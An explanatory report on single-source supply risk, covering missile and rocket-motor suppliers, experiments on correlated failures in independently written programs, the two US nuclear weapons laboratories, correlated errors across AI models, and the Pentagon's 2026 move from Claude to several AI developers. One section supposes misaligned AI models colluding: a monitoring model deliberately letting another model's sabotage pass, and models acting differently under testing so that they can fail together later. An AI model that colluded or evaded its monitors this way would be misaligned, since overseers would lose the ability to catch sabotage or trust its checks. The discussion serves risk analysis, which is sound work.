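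Suppose three companies can each assemble 1,000 missiles a year, and two suppliers can each make 1,000 motors. The country can produce 2,000 missiles a year, however many assembly lines it adds. If every missile is designed around the motor from one supplier, and nobody has qualified the other supplier's motor, a fire at that supplier stops all three companies. (A government that counts AI developers could make the same mistake if they all rely on one maker of chips.)

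Becoming a third supplier is expensive. A company that works with explosive materials needs enough land to keep its buildings far apart, and equipment that will not set off an explosion. Few civilian factories can start casting rocket propellant, although Gansler had hoped that factories with civilian customers could make munitions in an emergency. His idea might work for electronic cards.

Demand has also been a problem, because the armed forces tend to keep missile orders flat or postpone them when budgets are tight, and suppliers leave for more profitable work. The number of prime contractors for missiles and munitions fell from 30 to seven in three decades. This category is broader than the tactical missiles in the table, which again shows how much these counts depend on the definition.

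An often-quoted figure is that 98 per cent of lower-tier munitions suppliers were single or sole sources. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the figure combines single sources, where the buyer only has to qualify another company, with sole sources, where somebody has to create a competitor first. It also counts a simple bracket the same way as a rocket motor, although the bracket would be far easier to replace.

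### Lockheed, L3Harris and Aerojet

In 2018 Northrop Grumman bought Orbital ATK, which made solid rocket motors. The Federal Trade Commission allowed the purchase on condition that Northrop Grumman supply motors to its competitors on fair terms. A year later Boeing nevertheless withdrew from the competition to build a new intercontinental missile, saying the Pentagon's approach did not offer "a level playing field for fair competition". Boeing would have had to buy motors, and its competitor owned one of the two main suppliers. Northrop Grumman was left as the only bidder and won the contract.

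Lockheed Martin then tried to buy Aerojet Rocketdyne for $4.4 billion. The commission sued in January 2022 to stop the deal, arguing that Lockheed Martin could withhold motors from rival missile makers or charge them more. Lockheed Martin dropped the bid the following month. The government had made much the same argument about Northrop Grumman's radars in 1998.

L3Harris, an electronics company, bought Aerojet Rocketdyne in July 2023, and the commission did not try to stop it. L3Harris was not one of the main missile makers, so it had less reason to favour one of them. That seems a fair distinction, but neither decision added a motor maker. Blocking a merger can prevent a company from cutting off supplies to its competitors, but somebody still has to pay for a third supplier to get one.

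In its 2022 report, the Department of Defense called for closer scrutiny of mergers, more work for small companies and better access to technical data. Scrutiny of mergers varies between administrations. *The Incredibly Shrinking Defense Industry*, published by the watchdog group POGO when Raytheon planned to merge with United Technologies, said that the Obama administration had opposed mergers among the five largest contractors, while the first Trump administration had not endorsed that position. Raytheon and United Technologies seldom competed for the same contracts, which made their merger easier to approve.

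### Who is making the extra missiles?

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States sent Ukraine large numbers of anti-aircraft missiles, anti-tank missiles and artillery shells that it could not replace quickly. The Pentagon had bought no new Stinger anti-aircraft missiles for its own forces in about 18 years, and some of the missile's parts were no longer available. The United States was making roughly 14,000 heavy artillery shells a month, far fewer than Ukraine could use.

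The mergers had little to do with either of these shortages. No company, merged or not, can keep a missile line fully staffed for 18 years without orders from its main customer. A government-owned plant in Pennsylvania made many of the shell bodies, and the Army had decided how much capacity to keep there.

The 2026 war with Iran drew attention to missile defence, where each interceptor costs millions of dollars and is slow to build. Under an agreement announced early that year, Lockheed Martin is to raise its output of the most advanced Patriot interceptor from about 600 to 2,000 a year over seven years. A commitment of that length gives the company and its suppliers a reason to build new factories, which yearly orders often did not. The agreement expands the existing producer without adding a second one, and a fault in the interceptor's design would still affect every unit made.

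The company also needs more parts from its suppliers. Boeing makes the seeker that guides the interceptor to its target, and L3Harris makes the main rocket motor. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries builds Patriot interceptors in Japan under licence, but it needs Boeing's seekers too, so its factory offers little protection against a seeker shortage.

Rocket motors are the area where the Pentagon has done most to bring in new producers. It has given money to Anduril, a young weapons company, to expand its motor production, and has given smaller firms similar help. These companies could become second sources once their motors are qualified for particular missiles. But in January 2026 the Pentagon also agreed to invest $1 billion in the missile business of L3Harris, which will mainly enlarge an existing supplier. Expanding L3Harris may relieve the shortage sooner because its motors are already qualified,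 but a newcomer would do more to protect the Pentagon if L3Harris had a fire or raised its prices.

The "two-to-production" standard of November 2025 could require more second sources, but officials will be tempted to waive it when adding a second producer would delay urgent deliveries. The Pentagon could also use a leader-follower contract to pay Boeing to teach another company to make its seeker, but Boeing would have little reason to hurry, as was the case with Douglas and its ejection seat.

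Orders for 2,000 Patriot interceptors would be more than enough this time to support two producers, since the Navy kept two Tomahawk producers busy with 300 to 475 missiles a year. But a second assembly line would add few interceptors unless seeker production also grew.

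## When do two suppliers fail independently of each other?

Two suppliers fail independently only if the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely. Separate companies often do not meet that test. Two missile lines that need the same seeker, for example, will both stop if the seeker factory does. In an experiment published in 1986, programmers who had worked separately made many of the same mistakes. The United States kept two laboratories to design nuclear warheads, partly to guard against blind spots. Their reviews of each other's work have been useful, though nobody knows whether they justified the cost. AI models from different developers also give the same wrong answer much more often than they would by chance. A second developer therefore probably gives some protection against a flawed model, but much less than a fully independent one would.

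### The chance that both fail

Suppose each of two suppliers has a probability p of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail is p². If they always fail together, it is p. The correlation r measures how far a pair lies between these two cases:

probability that both fail = p² + r·p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) equals p − p², so the suppliers fail independently when r = 0 and always fail together when r = 1.

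| Correlation (r) | Both fail, if each fails 10 per cent of the time | Both fail, if each fails once in 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 per cent | 1 in a million |
| 0.1 | 1.9 per cent | 101 in a million |
| 0.5 | 5.5 per cent | about 500 in a million |
| 1 | 10 per cent | 1,000 in a million |

With p = 0.1, an independent second supplier cuts the risk of having no supplier from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. At a correlation of 0.5, it cuts the risk by less than half. Small correlations matter most when failures are rare. A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint risk in the middle column but multiplies it by about 100 in the last one. (Independence does not rule out bad luck, of course. Three different American launchers failed between January and May 1986.)

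The correlation also depends on the cause of the failure. Suppose each factory has a 5 per cent chance of a serious fire this year, and each design has a 5 per cent chance of a fault that makes the weapon unusable.

| Arrangement | Chance of having no usable supply (per cent) |
|---|---|
| One factory, one design | 9.8 |
| Two factories, one design | 5.2 |
| Two factories, two designs, design faults correlated at 0.5 | 3.1 |
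| Two factories, two designs, design faults independent | 1.0 |

A licensed copy (second row) reduces the fire risk from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent but leaves the risk of a design fault at 5 per cent. Intel's licensed chips fit this row, while the Air Force's two fighter engines were closer to one of the last two rows. It is hard to say which, because nobody knows in advance how closely the failures of two designs are correlated. The correlation could be high if, for example, both designs use the same rocket motor.

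### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Researchers can measure this correlation more easily in software than in weapons, because they can run a program a million times at little cost. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. With only two versions, it can detect a disagreement but cannot determine which is right. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its wing flaps and slats, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. Swedish railways used two programs for signalling and turned the lights red if the programs disagreed. Neither system could detect when both programs made the same mistake.

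Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, one specification for a simple anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program.

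This produced 27 programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from California. The researchers ran each on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already gone through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of inputs.

If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. Some pairs of programs overlapped heavily. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on all of them.

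About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, overlooked one of the two ways they could. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, because they had used experience from an earlier experiment to remove its ambiguities. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people who have never met make mistakes in the same places.

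Even so, using several programs made failures much rarer. A single program failed about 700 times in a million on average, while groups of three that decided by majority failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, the groups would have failed only about once in a million. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the groups' failure rate about fortyfold.

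### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading supporter of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They said the programs came from a casual classroom exercise, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much variety. In a UCLA experiment with stricter rules, six teams removed 82 faults before their programs were accepted, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

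In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults but never tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Two programs can fail on the same input even when their faults are different. Knight and Leveson also argued that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that the teams had little room to differ. They added that their own programs were at least as reliable as those in the UCLA experiments for which failure rates had been published.

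The critics' best evidence is a repetition of the test. A group led by NASA, which included one of the critics, John Kelly, examined 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. But voting again reduced failures. On average, a single program failed on 0.6 per cent of inputs and a group of three failed on 0.02 per cent.

The critics had a point about scale, since the students' programs averaged only about 550 lines. Professionals may also make different mistakes from students. But nobody in the dispute had shown that professionals' mistakes are more independent, and the faults in one program, written by a participant with more than ten years' experience, overlapped with those in a program by a student with none. Knight and Leveson said that their result might not apply to other programs. They objected to assuming independence without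 testing for it, particularly where lives were at risk.

Such a test may be impossible for the most reliable systems. American regulators want critical aircraft systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at that level. A government that worries about a rare but disastrous failure of two AI models at once has the same problem, because the correlation between their failures matters most when failures are too rare for anyone to measure it.

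Cost used to discourage people from writing several versions of a program. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), cheap AI-written code has led people to experiment with the practice again. But if one model writes all the versions, they may contain the same mistakes.

### Two nuclear weapon laboratories

The United States opened its first nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in 1943, and a second at Livermore, California, in 1952. The physicist Edward Teller pressed for the second because he thought Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) adds that the government wanted to create competition and reduce the risk of groupthink among designers. Livermore's task was to work on designs different from those of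 Los Alamos.

Livermore's first few nuclear weapon designs failed in tests in 1953 and 1954, but by 1955 it was succeeding. Livermore and Los Alamos held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War, which led to warheads small enough for submarine missiles.

Los Alamos and Livermore also tried to reduce the risk that an accident would scatter plutonium in different ways (Rezendes 1992, *Nuclear Weapons Complex*, testimony for GAO). Los Alamos designed a component that used uranium instead, while Livermore kept the plutonium but separated it from the high explosive.

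Los Alamos and Livermore were never completely independent. Livermore's warhead for the Peacekeeper missile included a major component from a Los Alamos design. A third laboratory, Sandia, designed the non-nuclear parts for both laboratories' weapons, so a mistake at Sandia could affect weapons from either.

The United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992, and its weapons laboratories now rely on computer simulations to judge whether a warhead will work. The laboratories use different codes and different models of how plutonium behaves. If two teams get similar results by different methods, both trust the results more, and if the results differ, they try to find out why.

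Since about 2008, each director has also asked a team at the other laboratory to assess the weapons that the director's own laboratory is responsible for. The team uses its own models and reports to the director who asked for the review. No funding depends on the result, so neither side has much reason to hide problems or exaggerate them.

### Did the second laboratory find errors?

Livermore once worked on an x-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb, and Los Alamos showed that it was not feasible. More recently, the two laboratories compared their plutonium models and resolved some long-standing differences, which made their simulations less uncertain.

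Other examples in the National Academies report give less support to keeping a complete second laboratory. A reviewer from Britain's nuclear weapons establishment found a mathematical error in a warhead's safety system that Sandia's own reviewers had missed. A nuclear fuel specialist who had never worked on weapons suggested a better way to study how plutonium ages. Outsiders helped in both cases, but neither case depended on having two American laboratories that did the same job.

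A rival can also raise false alarms. According to Washington Monthly, scientists from Livermore examined the W88, a warhead designed at Los Alamos, as the Cold War was ending, and wrongly judged it unsafe. But rivalry also helps outsiders learn about each laboratory's weaknesses, because people at one are happy to describe the other's problems.

Thorough checking takes a lot of work. In 1996 and 1997, two separate teams each examined the entire W76 warhead, including its design and test history. The government then replaced this method with smaller reviews that people found less cumbersome. In a later competition for a new warhead, the two laboratories criticised each other's designs in front of officials. Both designs improved, but the competition left the laboratories with a lasting mistrust of the agency that ran it.

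In 1991 each laboratory had more than 1,100 full-time staff working directly on weapons research and testing. The laboratories estimated that merging some of their facilities would save $50 million to $100 million a year, less than 1 per cent of the roughly $12 billion the country spent each year on its nuclear weapons complex. Rezendes warned that nobody had yet worked out what the mergers would cost. But the estimate covered only part of the duplication, and it came from the laboratories themselves, which both wanted to stay open.

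Mello (1996), a critic of the laboratories, argued that their reviews of each other had more to do with protecting programmes and funding than with objectivity. The National Academies committee disagreed and concluded that strong peer review and design competition increase confidence in the weapons. Its examples, which came largely from the laboratories themselves, show that outside review finds mistakes. But nobody has measured how many of those mistakes a single laboratory with good outside reviewers would have missed.

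The laboratories may also be growing more alike. Staff move between them, and officials have encouraged them to share codes and methods to save money. Some observers told the committee that this could reduce their independence. If both ran the same code, their results would agree even when the code was wrong.

### How often do AI models make the same mistakes?

Researchers can run similar tests on large language models, the AI systems that produce text, because many of these models have answered the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. One covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions, and the other covered 349 models and about 12,000 questions.

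When both models in a pair got a question on the first leaderboard wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second leaderboard, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

Using models from different developers made their errors only slightly more independent. On the first leaderboard, the wrong answers of two models from the same company matched about 2 percentage points more often than those of two otherwise similar models from different companies. Accuracy mattered more. The more accurate the two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, which is a problem for a government that wants several of the best models.

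Two models can choose the same wrong answer without sharing a misunderstanding. A question may have one tempting wrong option, or the answer key may be wrong, in which case two good models would appear to make the same mistake. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that some apparent patterns in models' errors came from the way researchers ran the test. For example, models may prefer a particular answer letter when they guess. Ali was looking for groups of questions that models get right or wrong together, so the finding does not refute Kim and colleagues, but it is a reason to interpret matching errors cautiously.

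Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with 20 employers, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked people at random, fewer than 1 per cent of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20 per cent received none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so shared error does not explain the whole difference.

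### Measurements from 2026

Companies often use one AI model to judge another's work. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten such judges. With that correlation, two judges that were each wrong 10 per cent of the time would both be wrong in 2.9 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent if their errors were independent.

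Together, the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for this is n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between them. With r at 0.21, the result stays below 4.8 however many similar judges one adds. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

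*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) covers 15 models from five families, all with publicly available weights. It compares the models' written answers with judgements read directly from their internal activity. For the judgements read from internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model is wrong 10 per cent of the time, that would lower the share of cases in which both are wrong from 4.2 to 3.3 per cent. The improvement is small, and the paper reports that a shared blind spot remained.

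*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a much higher correlation in forecasting. It compared predictions on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, whereas the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The 0.77 figure probably overstates how many flaws the models share, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. GPT-4o is also an old model by now.

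One result contradicts the finding that better models are more alike. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12, while the average correlation among a group of weaker models was 0.90. But the comparison used only 62 tasks, so the true correlation between Claude and Gemini could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.36. That range includes the averages found in the two studies of AI judgements.

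These studies also measure different things. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates how often two models are both wrong from how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A government that wants a backup model needs the two models to rarely be wrong together. If it uses one model to check another, it also matters how often their wrong answers match, because comparing their answers reveals an error only when the answers differ. In the example with a correlation of 0.21, both models are wrong in 2.9 per cent of cases. If they gave the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those, a comparison would miss errors in about 1.7 per cent of all cases.

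None of these studies measured the failures that would worry a defence ministry most, such as a hidden vulnerability that an enemy could exploit in two models at once. Mistakes on multiple-choice tests may be a poor guide to such failures.

### Where shared failures could come from

The most obvious shared cause of failure is training data. Developers train their models on much of the same web text, so an error that is widespread on the web can end up in all of them. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked models from four families about 300 writing systems and found that they erred in almost the same directions. The paper attributes this to web text, because the models came from different companies and differed in most other ways. The inference is reasonable, but the researchers did not test it by training models on different text.

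Developers also use similar training methods. They often reward models for answers that people or other models rate highly, and if raters everywhere prefer confident answers, models from several companies may become overconfident. Kim and colleagues found that two models' errors matched more often when the models had the same basic architecture or were similar in size, but their figures don't show why.

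A developer can also train a new model on the outputs of a rival's. This is a little like AMD copying Intel's microcode, because the new model can inherit mistakes along with useful knowledge. It might then look independent while being partly a copy. In Kim and colleagues' data, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. Outsiders cannot tell whether one was trained on the other's outputs, and none of these studies measured how much such training adds to shared errors.

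Sharing chip suppliers or data centres can disrupt several AI developers at once, but it would not make their models give the same wrong answer. According to American Affairs' *Solving America's Chip Manufacturing Crisis*, Nvidia, Google and Amazon all depend on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, for their most advanced chips. If TSMC's factories stopped, several developers would have trouble expanding at the same time, although their models could keep running on the chips they already had. An outage at a cloud company could stop two developers' models immediately if both ran in its data centres.

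So two developers may be independent in one way and not in another. Two companies with their own data centres could still train similar models on the same text, and two very different models could run in the same building. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware engineers look for causes of failure that could affect all their designs and change the designs accordingly, rather than relying on chance to make them different. A government could do some of this for AI fairly easily by asking developers which clouds they use. Finding out which training data two models share, or judging how much that matters, would be much harder. To check for shared errors more directly, Hossain and colleagues suggest testing the models on a small set of questions with trusted answers and seeing which ones they both get wrong.

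### Shared mistakes and deliberate cooperation

Models can make correlated errors without communicating or intending to. A separate worry is that several misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, might act together. Suppose a ministry uses one company's model to write software and another's to check it for sabotage. The second model might miss a harmful change because it shares the first model's blind spot, or it might recognise the change and deliberately let it pass.

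More developers would probably reduce the first risk, to the extent that their models differ. Their effect on the second is much less clear. Models from different developers might have conflicting goals and report each other, but they could also cooperate without sharing a goal, just as two missile makers can keep their prices high without liking each other. Cooperation might benefit both models if each expected to be caught without the other's help.

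The formula for joint failure is little help here because it treats the correlation as fixed. Cooperating models could behave differently from one another in tests, so that the measured correlation was low, and later deliberately fail together. The experiments described above tested for matching mistakes, not cooperation, so they provide no evidence about how likely this is or whether having more developers would prevent it.

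A second supplier protects a government when one working model is enough, but it can increase the danger when a single misaligned model could do serious harm. In that case, independence makes things worse. If each of two models has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least one is misaligned is 19 per cent if the risks are independent, and 14.5 per cent if the correlation is 0.5.

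## How has the US military tried to avoid depending on one AI developer?

The Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier AI developers in July 2025. When it got into a dispute with one of them, Anthropic, early in 2026, Claude was the only model from the four in use on its classified networks. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", signed agreements with eight other technology companies and spent much of the year moving classified work to other models. It now buys from several developers that have their own models, much as the Air Force bought two designs of fighter engine. But it did not pay to develop those models, and it has excluded a developer whose model some of its staff preferred.

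### Four agreements, one model in use

*Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each received a contract worth up to $200 million. The companies were to help the military use AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, in intelligence, office work and combat missions.

On classified networks, however, the Pentagon relied on Anthropic. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had also completed 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret clearance. Much of the military's use of Claude came through other companies' products, such as Palantir's Maven Smart System, which collects battlefield data and helps officers choose targets.

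A second source has to be qualified, and only Anthropic was qualified on these networks. The contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI gave the Pentagon three possible replacements, but it could not use any of them there at short notice.

In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work intended for more than 3 million staff and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on it. Officials said Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would soon follow, but Gemini was the only one of the four available there for almost nine months.

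The military had already lost an AI supplier in 2018, when Google withdrew from Project Maven after thousands of its employees protested. Google had been the main industry partner in the programme, which led to Palantir's platform. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) recounts that Palantir quickly took over the contract. So the Pentagon knew that a developer might leave because of how the military used its work.

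### What each side wanted

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

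Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for weapons that attack without human intervention, where a mistake could be grave. It also said that a promise to obey the law was not enough, because AI had made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered several times to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

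The Pentagon argued that the law should set the limits on military operations, and that a supplier that added its own limits would have a veto over those operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception.

An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Michael took this as a reason to doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he did not object to that use.

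Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems. This weakened Michael's argument that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a later version. Lin saw no evidence that it would, and noted that many other software suppliers could do the same.

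Later versions still matter for security of supply. A supplier that falls out with the Pentagon cannot take back a model it has delivered, but it can decline to provide the next one. AMD's customers faced a similar problem in 1985, when Intel would not let AMD make the 80386.

### The supply chain risk label

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He said the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from. If Anthropic refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential.

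Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that he had no legal power to order this.

The formal designation followed on 3 March and was narrower. It barred Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's national security systems, including when other contractors supplied them. Officials then gave the department 180 days to remove the products. On 4 March, Michael nevertheless emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

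The government also remained interested in Anthropic's newest work. In April the company announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and discussed it with White House officials. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) says that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using it. Lin saw this interest as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. The interest also suggests that having several suppliers of general-purpose models may not be enough if only one has a capability the government wants.

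### Seven companies, or eight?

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to bring AI onto its secret and top-secret networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. It added Oracle a few hours later, so some reports say seven companies and others eight. All agreed to lawful operational use of their technology. Some had not finished negotiating the details, and the Pentagon did not disclose what it would pay, if anything.

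The eight companies provided fewer than eight independent models. Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, offered proprietary frontier models. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies, and Oracle is also a cloud provider. He said the agreements also included open-source suppliers, presumably Nvidia and Reflection, a young company that Nvidia backs. The number of suppliers, like the number of defence contractors, therefore depends on what is counted. For closed frontier models, the Pentagon had kept three of its previous four developers, all but Anthropic, and now intended to use all three on classified networks.

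Michael told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Soon afterwards he promised that the Pentagon would never again depend on a single model, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says*. An Oracle executive told the news site Nextgov/FCW that officials wanted to replace Anthropic with four model providers instead of one.

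Michael later gave another reason that would have applied even without the dispute: the leading developer changes so often that a military tied to one model may end up with a mediocre one. Weapon buyers seldom have this problem, because a rival missile does not usually surpass the current one within a few months.

The Pentagon was also interested in much smaller companies. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) describes a surge of calls from the military to start-ups such as Smack Technologies, which has 19 people. Companies of that size may build useful military tools but are unlikely to replace a frontier developer.

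### The move to other models

ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, on 31 August. An unnamed official said the Pentagon wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock" (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). OpenAI had expected ChatGPT to arrive in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). The platform already had almost 1.7 million users by then (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

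Classified work was harder to move. On 10 September Michael said that about 90 per cent of it had moved off Claude, that Maven had switched months earlier, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The move would then be complete about seven months after the break with Anthropic and about a month after the original 180-day period ended.

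Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement. But the reports they link to about difficulties removing Claude date from March, so those reports do not contradict what Michael said in September. His figure of 90 per cent is the best available, though he was the official responsible for the move and did not explain what it was a percentage of.

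People also disagree about whether the new models are as good. In the spring, Pentagon staff and contractors told Reuters they were reluctant to give up Claude, which many of them thought was better than the alternatives, according to PYMNTS's *Pentagon Taps Seven AI Firms for Classified Networks* (2026). In September, Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much more than Claude, and that Grok was faster than both. Both accounts could be right, because the models had changed between them.

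### What it takes to switch

A private user can change AI models in minutes. The Pentagon has to do much more:

- The developer needs a security clearance before it can support classified projects.
- Cloud companies and the Pentagon test the security of each new model and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Developers cannot patch a model like ordinary software, so they train a replacement, and the testing starts again.
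- Engineers have to connect the model to protected networks. Michael said that this took so much work that he could not simply turn on a few other models when the dispute began.
- Contractors have to find every product in which they use the old model, and change and retest it.
- Users have to learn how the new model behaves and when it is likely to be wrong.

Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop in *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* that having several models may help with the last of these. People who can compare answers soon notice that the models do not all work the same way.

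Companies told Reuters that getting an AI system approved for classified networks used to take 18 months or more and now takes less than three. This could make a bigger difference to the Pentagon's choice of suppliers than any of the agreements. If a developer releases a new model every four months, a model that takes 18 months to approve is four versions out of date by the time the military can use it, while one approved in three months could be in use before its successor appears.

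The figure comes from companies that want the work, and they did not say which checks the Pentagon had shortened or dropped. Some approvals were still slow. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT went through months of security testing just for unclassified work. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that in June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude.

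Keeping several suppliers also multiplies this work. Three developers that each release a model every four months would give the Pentagon nine models a year to test. An AI developer has to qualify each new model, whereas a missile maker qualifies once for a design that may stay in production for decades. If the Pentagon falls behind on testing, its second supplier will have a contract but no tested model ready to use.

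The Pentagon still depended on Palantir after changing the model inside Maven. Toh and Mullins point out that Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers funded its development. With several models available, the Pentagon can replace a model's developer without replacing Maven, but replacing Palantir would mean replacing Maven too.

### Why two courts disagreed

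Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. Judge Lin issued a temporary order in Anthropic's favour in one case on 26 March. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation made under the other law. The appeals court gave more weight to military decisions during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Both courts issued their full rulings later in the year.

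| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's public statements? | Yes | No |
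| Ruling | Set the designation aside on 27 August | Upheld the designation on 25 September, by two votes to one |

The difference in wording between the two laws explains much of the disagreement. Under the narrower law, Lin held that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, said the court had "no quarrel" with that reading, but held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each version, and he held that the 2018 law applies if that training could stop Claude from doing what the Pentagon needs.

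The courts also disagreed about the Constitution, which the wording does not explain. Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them. She relied partly on the public attacks by Trump and Hegseth, and on the Pentagon having written its justification after Hegseth announced the result. The majority in Washington thought officials had acted because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential.

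The courts also treated the lack of warning differently. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon needed to move quickly. It added that Anthropic had since made its case and that Hegseth had rejected it in June, so an earlier hearing would have made no difference.

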